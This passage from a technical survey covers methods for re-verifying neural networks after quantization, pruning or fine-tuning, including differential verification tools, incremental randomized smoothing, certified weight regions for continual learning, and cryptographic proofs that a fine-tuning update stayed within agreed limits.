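When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input that most affects the difference between the two networks, which it finds by comparing their gradients. ReluVal instead splits the input that most affects a single network's output. In one of the paper's examples, x1 has the greater effect on the output, but the networks differ most in the weight on x2. ReluDiff therefore splits x2, since splitting x1, as ReluVal's rule would, does little to tighten the bound on the difference.

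### Results on truncated weights

Paulsen and colleagues tested the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three digit classifiers and one network that recognises activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. They made each new network by converting the old one's weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. The tools then had to prove that an output score never changed by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance was 0.05 for ACAS Xu, whose scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 for the digit classifiers, whose scores typically range from −10 to 10.

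| Problems | Total | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel changes slightly | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, three pixels change freely | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity recognition | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 problems, against 413 for ReluVal. For one ACAS Xu property on 42 networks, ReluVal took over six hours because it divided the input range into more than 66 million pieces, while ReluDiff divided it into about 66,000 and took less than a minute. On the largest digit classifier, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 problems when every pixel could change by 3 out of 255 brightness levels.

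These tests measure how well the tools prove that two networks are close, not how often an old verdict still holds for the new network or how this approach compares with verifying the property directly on the new network. Whether a tolerance is useful depends on the old network's margin, the gap between two scores. With a tolerance of 0.05 on each score, that gap can shrink by 0.1, a tenth of the range of ACAS Xu scores. In these tests, ReluDiff bounds only the score of one target label, and a robustness verdict would also need bounds on the other labels' scores.

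### Sloped bounds and named differences

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) reduces the error at unstable neurons. Like ReluVal, ReluDiff keeps each range as a formula in the inputs where possible, so that terms can cancel in later layers. But at a pair of unstable neurons, it replaces the formula for the difference with two constants. Suppose the difference before ReLU is d = 0.1x1 − 0.1x2, with both inputs between −2 and 2. ReluDiff bounds the difference after ReLU between −0.4 and 0.4, while NeuroDiff bounds it between d/2 − 0.2 and d/2 + 0.2. NeuroDiff's range is therefore 0 to 0.4 when d is 0.4, and −0.4 to 0 when d is −0.4. Its sloped bounds enclose half the area of ReluDiff's constant bounds and keep the inputs in the formula.

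NeuroDiff also represents some of these differences with variables, such as x3, and carries them into later layers. If the next layer adds x3 in one place and subtracts it in another, the two terms cancel exactly. If NeuroDiff kept only the range [−0.4, 0.4], the result would be [−0.8, 0.8]. Each variable makes the matrices larger and slows the calculation, so NeuroDiff adds only a limited number, starting with the earliest layers, where errors can grow the most.

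The paper illustrates these steps on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, whose weights an update rounds to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting separate output bounds | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| With sloped bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| With sloped bounds and a named difference | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On the same 49 networks, again with weights cut to 16 bits, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as an upgraded version of ReluDiff. The gain was largest for strict tolerances. When the ACAS Xu tolerance was lowered from 0.05 to 0.01, the results table shows 138 proofs for NeuroDiff and 91 for ReluDiff, a difference of 47, although the paper's text gives the difference as 53.

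For the largest digit classifier, the paper reports that the average bound on the change in a score, before any splitting, was 0.20 with NeuroDiff and 0.59 with ReluDiff when each pixel could change by 3 brightness levels. At 8 levels, the bounds were 1.30 and 3.80. A verifier would have to subtract these amounts from the old margin, so a margin of 2 on that one score would stay positive at 8 levels with NeuroDiff but not with ReluDiff. Of NeuroDiff's two improvements, sloped bounds alone made the 8-level bound 1.59 times as tight and named differences alone made it 1.01 times as tight, while using both made it 2.93 times as tight.

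### Pruned networks and the same label

In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues replaced the intervals with zonotopes. Their tool, VeryDiff, propagates one zonotope each for the old network, the new network and their difference. All three share inputs and error terms, so more of the error cancels.

The new networks in these experiments were made by pruning rather than by rounding weights, and some were then trained further. This makes the experiments closer to fine-tuning than those with ReluDiff and NeuroDiff. The table shows how many cases each tool proved equivalent. Speedups are medians over the problems that both tools solved.

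| Networks | Compared with | VeryDiff proved | Other tool proved | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15.4 |
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 516.9 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43.1 |
| Digits | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| Particle jets | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 324.5 |

The speedup of 516.9 probably overstates VeryDiff's advantage, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on those problems tightening the bounds on individual neurons. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples among the digit classifiers (110 against 62), which Teuber and colleagues attribute to its attack methods. VeryDiff splits only the input range and doesn't guarantee an answer in every case.

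All rows but the last concern how much the scores change. A developer who compresses a classifier may care more about whether the new network always picks the same label as the old one. Two networks can have very similar scores and still pick different labels where the two highest scores are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference slowed verification down and didn't help to prove that labels match.

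This is because the requirement has no margin. If the input region contains a point where the old network's top two scores are equal, even a difference of 0.001 between the networks' scores could change the label there. The bound on the difference then rules out almost nothing more than separate bounds on the two networks would.

Teuber and colleagues restored a margin by requiring the two networks to give the same label only where the old network is confident. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the top label has probability δ or more, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this gap is about 2.2, so the label can't change if no score moves by more than 1.09. VeryDiff combines the gap with the three zonotopes in a linear program,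 which can prove more cases than comparing each score's movement with half the gap.

Here the margin comes from the definition of the property, so no earlier proof about the old network is required. The guarantee can also cover a much larger region than the area around one image. The experiment used networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Pruned networks are attractive there because of strict time limits. VeryDiff solved 77 of the verification problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 18.

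However, the confidence threshold can be too high to be useful. For three networks, both tools could prove the property only for inputs that the old network classified with a probability of at least 0.9999999. There may be few such inputs, and if there are none, the property holds without ruling out any change of label. The guarantee also relies on the old network's confidence being a good sign that its label is right.

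In the worst case, comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same label is coNP-complete, and earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether their scores always stay within a tolerance of each other. The speedups therefore depend on how similar the networks are.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to updates that replace a network's activation functions with polynomials. The extended tool bounds how far the polynomial version can differ from the original.

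*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) bounds the difference between a single network's outputs on two nearby inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce a new way to split the same problem into cases. When the bound on the difference is too loose, their tool, SABRE, separates the case where a neuron's input rises between the two network inputs from the case where it falls. On 817 problems, this worked better than splitting on whether a neuron is active. The same split makes sense for an old and a new network on one input, because a neuron's input also either rises or falls between the networks, but Fukuda and colleagues compared only different inputs to the same network.

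### Why separately trained networks lose the advantage

Cutting a weight from 32 to 16 bits usually changes it by less than 0.1%. The term (w′ − w)h is then tiny in every layer, and most neurons stay active or inactive as before. When both neurons of a pair are active, their difference passes through ReLU without approximation. Coarser quantization and light pruning change the network more, but still leave most of it intact.

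Networks trained from different random starts have none of these advantages. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons of the small network leaves its function unchanged, so the true difference is 0, but ReluDiff then pairs ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x). The difference between their inputs is −2x, which ranges from −2 to 2. After ReLU, the limits in the last row of the table of cases reduce this range to [−1, 1], which is also what subtracting the two output ranges gives. The other pair has the same range, so the bound on the change in y is [−2, 2], the same as subtracting separate interval bounds on the whole networks.

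Matching the neurons correctly before the comparison would solve the problem in this case. But in two independently trained networks, many neurons may have no counterpart. If one neuron of a pair is active and the other inactive, the difference is the active neuron's entire value. With enough such pairs, computing the difference adds work without tightening the bound.

This follows from the rules for propagating differences, but none of the experiments with ReluDiff, NeuroDiff or VeryDiff described here test it. Paulsen and Wang suggest that NeuroDiff could compare networks trained on slightly different data, but they tested it only on networks with truncated weights. Teuber and colleagues warn that larger weight differences may reduce VeryDiff's speedup. It is unknown how much ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights before the advantage disappears.

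### Randomized smoothing

Exact tools have trouble with networks of a few thousand neurons, and modern image classifiers are far larger. Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for these larger networks by treating the classifier as a black box.

Take a classifier f and an input x. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and record the label that f gives to the noisy image. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would give most often over all possible noise. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the label of g stays the same for every input within the certified radius

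R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

measured as the Euclidean distance from x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

The formula comes from a worst-case bound. Moving x by a distance r shifts all the noisy images by r/σ standard deviations, which at worst lowers the top label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This reaches one half when r equals σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

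Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier runs f on many noisy copies of x, often 100,000, and counts how often f outputs each label. From these counts, it calculates a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%. This takes a long time, and the counts no longer apply after f is updated.

### Estimating how often the classifiers disagree

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the old count by estimating how often the old and new classifiers disagree on noisy copies of the same image. Let ζ be an upper limit on the probability of disagreement. Whenever the old classifier gives the top label and the two agree, the new classifier gives it too. The new probability is therefore at least p − ζ, and as long as this is above one half, the new radius is

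R′ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, the old radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the classifiers disagree on at most 2% of the noisy copies, the new probability is at least 0.88. Since Φ⁻¹(0.88) is about 1.17, the new radius is 0.59. As with ReluDiff, the verifier takes the old result and subtracts a bound on the difference, but here both are probabilities.

This saves time because rare events take fewer samples to estimate. The random error in an estimated probability q is proportional to √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of samples. The product q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when q is 0.05. Ugare and colleagues calculate that reaching an error of 0.5% with 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples when q is 0.5 and 41,500 when q is 0.05. In their tests, the average upper limit on disagreement was 0.010 or lower after 8-bit quantization or the removal of 10% of the weights,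 so the true rate was probably smaller.

For example, suppose the old classifier gave the top label for 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, so p is at least about 0.897, and the developer can run the new classifier only 1,000 times. If the new classifier also gives that label 90% of the time, a fresh estimate gives a lower bound of only about 0.87 on its probability, and a radius of 0.56 for σ = 0.5. But if the two classifiers disagree on 2 of the 1,000 copies, the upper bound on disagreement is about 0.011. Subtracting that from 0.897 leaves 0.886, which gives a radius of 0.60.

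The certifier must store the old top label, its probability limit, the old predictions and the random seeds that generated the noise. It can then recreate the noisy images and run only the new classifier on them, which halves the work of estimating ζ. If p is already close to 1, the new probability is as easy to estimate as the disagreement, and subtracting ζ would only shrink the radius. The method therefore switches to ordinary smoothing when p is above a threshold, which Ugare and colleagues set at 0.99 or 0.995.

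### Results on larger image classifiers

Ugare and colleagues tested three residual networks, a common type of deep image classifier. ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 classified CIFAR-10 images, and ResNet-50 classified larger photographs from ImageNet. They updated the networks by quantizing them to two 16-bit formats or 8-bit integers, or by pruning 5%, 10% or 20% of the weights.

The largest speedup was for ResNet-110 with 8-bit weights. Certifying 500 images to the same average radius took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speedup of 4.1 times. For ResNet-50, the time to reach an average radius of 0.90 fell from 53.93 to 40.58 hours, a speedup of 1.33 times.

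A broader comparison used fewer samples and averaged the speedup over different sample sizes. The table shows the results for standard 16-bit floating-point weights and for pruning.

| Network | σ | 16-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| | 1.0 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
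| | 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| | 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

Speedups fall as pruning removes more weights, because the two classifiers disagree more often. The paper's text gives 0.99 as the lowest speedup for pruning, but its table includes 0.87, so reuse was sometimes slower than starting from scratch. More noise makes the top label less certain, which moves p away from 1, so a fresh estimate takes more computation. Reuse then saves more, but the classifier may be less accurate with more noise.

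Reuse also helps mainly when the developer can draw only a few samples for the new classifier. Accounting for ζ always reduces the radius, and certifying from scratch gives a better result once the developer can draw about 70% as many samples for the new classifier as for the old one.

*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adapts the method to models that work with both images and text.

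### A proof or a statistical estimate

ReluDiff and its successors prove a bound that holds for every input in the region. The region can be any box of inputs, including the flight situations in the ACAS Xu properties, but the largest network in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff experiments had only 4,096 hidden neurons.

Incremental smoothing works on much larger networks, but with Ugare and colleagues' settings, each certificate has up to a 0.2% chance of being wrong. The guarantee also covers only changes within some distance of a given image. It applies to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network without the noise can't rely on it. Running the smoothed classifier takes many passes through the network for every prediction.

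Smoothing has an advantage when an update rearranges the network, because it compares the two networks' labels rather than their weights. Swapping neurons within a layer changes no labels, so the radius shrinks only by the small allowance for sampling error. In principle, the count from the old network could help certify a separately trained one, provided the two classifiers usually agree under noise.

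Ugare and colleagues' main experiments don't include retrained or fine-tuned networks, which may disagree with the original far more often than quantized ones do. If fine-tuning raised the disagreement in the earlier example from 2% to 15%, the proved probability would fall to 0.75 and the radius to 0.34. At 40%, the old count would not certify any radius, even if the new classifier were more robust.

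## Certifying a region of weights before fine-tuning

All the tools so far run after an update has produced new weights. A developer can instead prove the property first for a whole set of weights, then keep every later update inside that set. The range of output biases from 1 to 2 in the first section was one such certified region, and so were the intervals that Wei and Liu used in place of exact weights. A region is only useful if it allows the weights to change enough for fine-tuning, and in deep networks it usually allows very little change.

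### Bound propagation with interval weights

In the small network, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], let each of the four weights move by up to r and keep the biases fixed. As long as r is below 1, the input weights keep their signs, so the old split still works. In the leaf with neuron 1 active, h2 is 0, h1 is at most 1 + r, and the output weight on h1 is no lower than −(1 + r). Therefore

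y ≥ 1.5 − (1 + r)²,

and the other leaf gives the same bound. The property holds for the whole region if (1 + r)² is at most 1.5, which allows r to be about 0.22. No larger r would work, because the worst weights in the region reach the bound exactly at x = 1. If the three biases can also move by r, the limit falls to about 0.12.

Adding layers shrinks the region even when the bounds are exact. In a chain with one neuron per layer, where every weight is 1 and the input is at most 1, the output of L layers can reach (1 + r)ᴸ if each weight can grow by r. To keep the output within the same limit of 1.5, r can be at most about 0.04 for 10 layers and 0.008 for 50.

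In ordinary networks, the bounds also become loose. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights wⱼ, each of which can move by ε, and inputs zⱼ, each of which can move by ρⱼ. Its weighted sum can then move by at most

sum over j of |wⱼ|ρⱼ, plus ε times the sum over j of (|zⱼ| + ρⱼ).

The first part is the uncertainty from earlier layers, multiplied by the neuron's absolute weights. If each neuron has 100 incoming weights with an average size of 0.1, the uncertainty can grow tenfold in every layer. The second part is the uncertainty this layer adds, which increases with the number of inputs.

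Real changes rarely grow this fast because they partly cancel. Intervals do not capture this cancellation because they treat neurons as unrelated, even when the same weight change affects them all.

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this growth when only one hidden layer changes. Like the earlier norm-based bound on output change, the formula multiplies the change by a factor for each later layer. For a hidden layer, this factor is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron.

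### Certificates for a single changed layer

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) computes how far the weights of one layer can move before the network might change the label of an unaltered image. The method encloses each unstable ReLU between two sloping lines and propagates these bounds to the class scores. It then uses binary search to find the largest weight change for which the bounds still guarantee the label.

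They also ran an attack that changes the weights of one layer to make the network mislabel chosen images. The table shows both results for a ten-layer digit classifier.

| Layer changed | Certified change per weight | Largest change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

Between layers 10 and 7, the certified change falls by a factor of about 4,000, while the attack's change falls by less than half. The attack may not find the smallest harmful change, so the true limit could be lower. But Weng and colleagues also attribute the certificate's drop to bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers.

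For weights between −1 and 1, rounding to eight bits moves each weight by up to about 0.004. The certificate would cover this change in the last layer but not in any of the three before it.

Weng and colleagues used the certified limits to guide quantization. They computed a limit for each of 100 training images and usually kept the rounded weights within the median of these limits. This raised test accuracy by about 10% for an eight-layer classifier of house numbers, but a median limit doesn't guarantee the label of every image. Accuracy also changed little across limits within the certified range, so the gain may come mostly from keeping the rounded weights close to the originals.

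### Training inside nested boxes

A network that learns one task after another often gets worse at the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most remedies discourage harmful weight changes but don't rule them out. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced InterContiNet, which limits forgetting by giving every weight a range:

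1. Train the network on the first task in the usual way.
2. Put a wide range around each trained weight. Together, the ranges form a box.
3. Narrow the ranges by gradient descent until the worst-case accuracy on the task reaches a chosen share of the network's actual accuracy.
4. Train on the next task without leaving the box, then make a smaller box inside it in the same way.

To find the worst-case accuracy, InterContiNet propagates the weight ranges for each training example. It counts an example as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class. Each new box lies inside the last, so all earlier guarantees still hold. (One inequality in the printed theorem points the wrong way, but the argument only needs the fact that a smaller box can't contain worse weights.)

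Guaranteeing a smaller share of the network's accuracy on its first task leaves wider weight ranges, so the network can learn more from later tasks. In one test, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, so a 95% share would guarantee at least 90.5% on that task from then on.

Wołczyk and colleagues split the ten classes of each dataset into five tasks of two classes. In the first and easiest setting, the network is given the task each image belongs to. In the second, it uses the same two labels for every task. In the third, it chooses among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks after training on all of them.

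| Data and setting | Plain training | Best other method | InterContiNet | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 96.3% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 90% |
| Digits, same two labels | 64.6% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 80% |
| Digits, all ten classes | 19.0% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 80% |
| Photographs, task known | 64.7% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 10% |
| Photographs, same two labels | 69.2% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 10% |
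| Photographs, all ten classes | 15.6% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 10% |

A network can have a guarantee of 80% and an average accuracy of 40.7%, because the guarantee applies to the accuracy the network reached on each task when it learned that task. That accuracy will be low for a later task if the box leaves too little room to learn it.

On photographs, the guarantee is almost meaningless because InterContiNet guarantees at most 10% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Its measured accuracy is much higher, but nothing guarantees that later training will preserve it. Looser interval bounds probably explain much of the difference between the digit and photograph guarantees, since the digit network had two hidden layers of 400 neurons, while the photograph network was AlexNet, a deeper convolutional network.

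The guarantees also apply only to training examples. And InterContiNet can't handle batch normalization, a common layer that rescales values using running averages of earlier data, because later training can change those averages.

### Locally invariant domains

InterContiNet searches for a box that meets the accuracy threshold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for the largest such box, and treat this search as a separate problem from training. They cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that permits planned updates to medical software if developers can show in advance that the updates are safe.

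Let θ be the current weights and φ a score for how badly a network does on an example, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weights that contains θ and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where the average is over the distribution that produces the examples (x, y). With this φ and δ = 0.1, every network in T is right on at least 90% of examples on average.

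Finding the largest such set of any shape is intractable, so the search uses simple shapes. The paper names boxes and zonotopes but develops the method only for boxes. A box has a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and θ doesn't have to be at its centre. In the small network, for example, raising an output weight never lowers y, so that weight's range could extend upwards without limit.

The search balances the size of the box against its worst-case error. It maximizes

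size of T + λ × (δ − worst-case error over T),

where interval propagation supplies an upper bound on the error. The number λ acts as a price for exceeding the limit. When the error bound is above δ, λ rises and the box shrinks. When the bound is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow. The search adjusts the box and λ in turn by gradient steps.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for the box using the probability the network assigns to the correct class. They compute the finished box's certificate from actual accuracy, so a poor search can make the box small or useless but can't make the certificate false.

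After the search, the developer can fine-tune with any data and any training method, as long as the weights end up inside the box. If training moves a weight out of its range, projection moves it back to the nearest limit. Suppose the small network's box has r = 0.22 and fine-tuning produces an input weight of 1.1 and an output weight of −1.6 for neuron 1. Projection keeps the 1.1 but changes −1.6 to −1.22. The minimum of y is then 1.5 − 1.1 × 1.22 ≈ 0.16, so the property holds. However, the projected weights may do worse on the new task than the unprojected ones.

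To protect several tasks, the developer computes a box of allowed weights for each and keeps the weights in the overlap. If the first task allows a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 1.1 and 1.5, only values from 1.1 to 1.2 protect both. The overlap can only shrink as tasks accumulate, unless the developer keeps some old data and uses it to compute a new region around the latest weights.

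### The largest box may not be the most useful

In the small network, let the input weights move by up to a and the output weights by up to b. The property holds over this box if (1 + a)(1 + b) ≤ 1.5. Maximizing the box's volume gives a = b = 0.22. Maximizing the sum of the widths of the ranges instead freezes one layer and lets the weights of the other move by up to 0.5. An update that changes only the output weights by 0.4 fits in the box that freezes the input weights but not in the one with equal ranges.

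A developer can save several of these boxes and choose one when the new task is known, but the new weights must all fit in the same box. Moving both layers by 0.5 would give 1.5² = 2.25, which exceeds the limit.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. Their search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early. Later steps seemed to widen the ranges of weights that had little effect on the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed nearly frozen. The researchers therefore save boxes during the search and stop it before it converges. When training on the next task, they can project the weights onto the saved box that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

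The search can also favour certain weights from the start. One approach estimates which weights matter most for the old task, freezes them and searches for ranges only for the rest. If some data from the next task is available, the search can instead give wider ranges to the weights that matter for that task. The paper calls this a look-ahead buffer.

In a test with a pair of digit tasks, in the setting with all classes, a box made without freezing weights or using look-ahead data allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39%. With look-ahead data, the best result was 73%, with 82.5% of the weights frozen, but freezing 95% cut accuracy to 7% or less. Results varied widely over the 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 percentage points for the best look-ahead setting and about 25 without look-ahead.

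### What the certificate covers

The region for the small network guarantees y ≥ 0 for every x between −1 and 1, but a locally invariant domain for accuracy guarantees only an average over a distribution of examples. If the certificate guarantees 90% accuracy, an update can still change which 10% of examples the network gets wrong, and those errors could all involve one group of people or one dangerous situation. The certificate also doesn't cover altered images unless φ measures robustness to them, and in the experiments φ measured accuracy.

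Nobody can compute the average over the whole distribution, so the certificate relies on N sampled examples and has some probability β of being wrong. If φ is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, requires the developer to subtract

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

from the worst-case accuracy on the sample. For β = 0.01, this is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.5 with 10,000. A box with a worst-case accuracy of 90% on 10,000 examples therefore guarantees 88.5% on the distribution, with 99% confidence. InterContiNet makes no such correction.

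This calculation is valid only if the examples were not used to choose the weights or the box. The paper's text specifies held-out examples, but its printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and to find the box. The paper also doesn't give the value of β used for its plotted certificates. A developer who picks the best of several boxes must also account for that choice. Dividing β by the number of boxes is enough, and for ten boxes and 10,000 examples it raises the correction only from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

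Averaging also makes the certificate pessimistic, because interval propagation finds the worst weights separately for each example. Suppose a weight can range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the network gets one example wrong only when the weight is below 0.9 and another only when it is above 1.1. The network always gets at least one of the two right, so its accuracy never falls below 50%. But the certified accuracy is 0%, because each example is wrong for some permitted weight.

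### Experiments with digits, photographs and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran four sets of experiments. They show certified and measured accuracy in charts and don't list the values.

| Experiment | Network | Weights that could move |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | two convolutional layers and one dense layer | all |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | the last layer or layers |
| Hate speech | a language model's text embeddings and a linear classifier | the linear classifier |
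| Sentiment in several languages | the same arrangement | the linear classifier |

For digits, they used the same three settings as InterContiNet and averaged results over 100 runs. When the network was given each input's task, all the continual learning methods learned new tasks and retained old ones. In the two harder settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but the certified method remained competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. With 15,000 stored examples from old tasks, it beat A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data, in the setting with all ten classes.

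This network is small. Its two convolutional layers have only eight channels each and about 1,800 weights in total. In deeper networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the ranges for early layers to become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen.

The photograph experiments used a ResNet-18 that was trained in full on the first task and then mostly frozen. According to the main text, only the final linear layer could change, but the appendix describes a small multi-layer classifier on top of the frozen network. In the setting with the same two labels, the method was more accurate than the others, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the others' actual accuracy. The setting with all ten classes was very difficult for every method.

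For hate speech, they used five language models to turn comments into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. They trained a linear classifier on one dataset of toxic comments, certified a region for its weights, and then fine-tuned it on each of five other datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the first dataset, and the measured accuracy there was higher than the guarantee. Accuracy on the new dataset sometimes fell slightly, but sometimes matched or exceeded the baseline.

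That baseline used a single embedding model, M2-BERT, for all comparisons. The paper describes it in one place as trained with a method that discourages forgetting and in another as unconstrained. A different embedding model could beat this baseline simply because its embeddings are better, so the comparison doesn't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

In the last experiment, they trained a sentiment classifier on English text and updated it for other languages. With three of the embedding models, accuracy was close to that of an ordinary method for reducing forgetting, and sometimes higher. The certificates again guaranteed useful accuracy in English.

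In the text experiments, each certificate covers an update to a single linear layer, which is the easiest case for interval bounds, while the language models stay unchanged. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present these experiments as evidence that formal guarantees can work in practical systems built on language models, but the experiments don't show that a useful region exists for fine-tuning a language model's internal weights.

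In the digit experiments, the new method kept more room for later tasks than InterContiNet, whose ranges often collapsed to almost nothing. InterContiNet is also hard to tune. In its published settings, the step size for adjusting the ranges varies from 1,000 to 10⁻²⁰. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this to loose interval bounds.

On a pair of digit tasks, training and certification took 43.2 seconds with the new method, including 12.9 seconds to find the region. With InterContiNet they took 70.1 seconds, including 51.8 to find the region. Plain training took 16.1 seconds, so finding the region accounts for about half of the new method's extra time. Much of the rest probably comes from projecting the weights during training.

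### Proving that an update followed the rules

A developer who has the weights can easily check whether they lie in a certified region, but a regulator or customer often can't, because companies keep their weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes cryptographic proofs that, without revealing the weights, show an update stayed within agreed limits.

The company that made the original model publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights but doesn't disclose them. Whoever fine-tunes the model publishes another for the new weights, along with a proof that the difference between the two versions meets one of three conditions:

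- **The change is small.** The protocol gives each weight's change a random plus or minus sign and adds the results. The typical size of this sum equals the norm of the whole change, the square root of its summed squares. The proof shows that many such sums stay below a threshold.
- **The change has low rank.** A matrix of rank r is a sum of r products of one column and one row. The protocol writes both sides of this equation as polynomials and compares them at a random point, where two different polynomials almost never agree.
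- **The change is sparse.** The fine-tuner commits to a list of at most k changed weights. The protocol multiplies every weight's actual change by a random number, adds the results and checks that the listed changes give the same total.

Shang and colleagues tested these proofs on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA.

| Part of GPT-2 | Blocks | Limit on the change | Proof size | Time to make the proof |
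|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48 | rank 8 | 106 KB | 1.4 minutes |
| Feedforward | 24 | norm 3.0 | 1.6 MB | 4.6 minutes |
| Token embedding | 1 | 200 weights | 30 KB | 12.4 seconds |

The proofs totaled 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of weight changes, and checking them took 10.5 milliseconds. When the permitted rank was lowered to 4, the check correctly rejected every attention block. These figures come from a prototype that only simulates part of the cryptography, so a secure version could have different proof sizes and checking times.

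The norm check also appears weaker than the paper claims. With 40 random sums and an error probability of 0.005, the printed formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 times the permitted norm. If the update's norm is 1.5 times the permitted norm, a random sum exceeds this threshold only about once in 300 tries. Such an update would therefore pass on all 40 sums almost nine times out of ten, but the paper reports that the check rejected 498 of 500. The experiment may have used a stricter threshold than the printed one. The soundness proof also contains an error. It treats a limit on how often the sums are large as a limit on how often they are small.

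Because the proofs constrain only the weights, Shang and colleagues recommend also testing the model's behaviour. A limit on the norm of the weight change could in principle show that a model lies in a certified region, because no single weight can change by more than that norm. But the limit would have to be small. In a GPT-2 feedforward matrix with 2.4 million weights, a change with a norm of 3.0 alters each weight by only 0.002 if it is spread evenly, but it could instead alter a single weight by 3.0.

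Limits on rank and sparsity don't restrict the size of a change. Changing one output weight of the small network from −1 to −1.6 is the sparsest possible update, and it makes the property false.

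## Retraining so that the old proof still holds

A certified weight region limits training in advance. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) instead let every weight change, steer training towards networks that the old proof still covers, and correct the trained network if it breaks a property. Their main aim is to keep proved properties true rather than to save verification time.

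### How the old certificate enters training

Their certificate stores the range that the verifier DeepPoly computes for each neuron when it proves the property on the original network. These ranges must fit together layer by layer, as Cheng and Yan's stored sets do.

Before retraining, the method randomly samples up to ten inputs from the property's input set, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new data. This step needs only the specification and the old network, not the proof.

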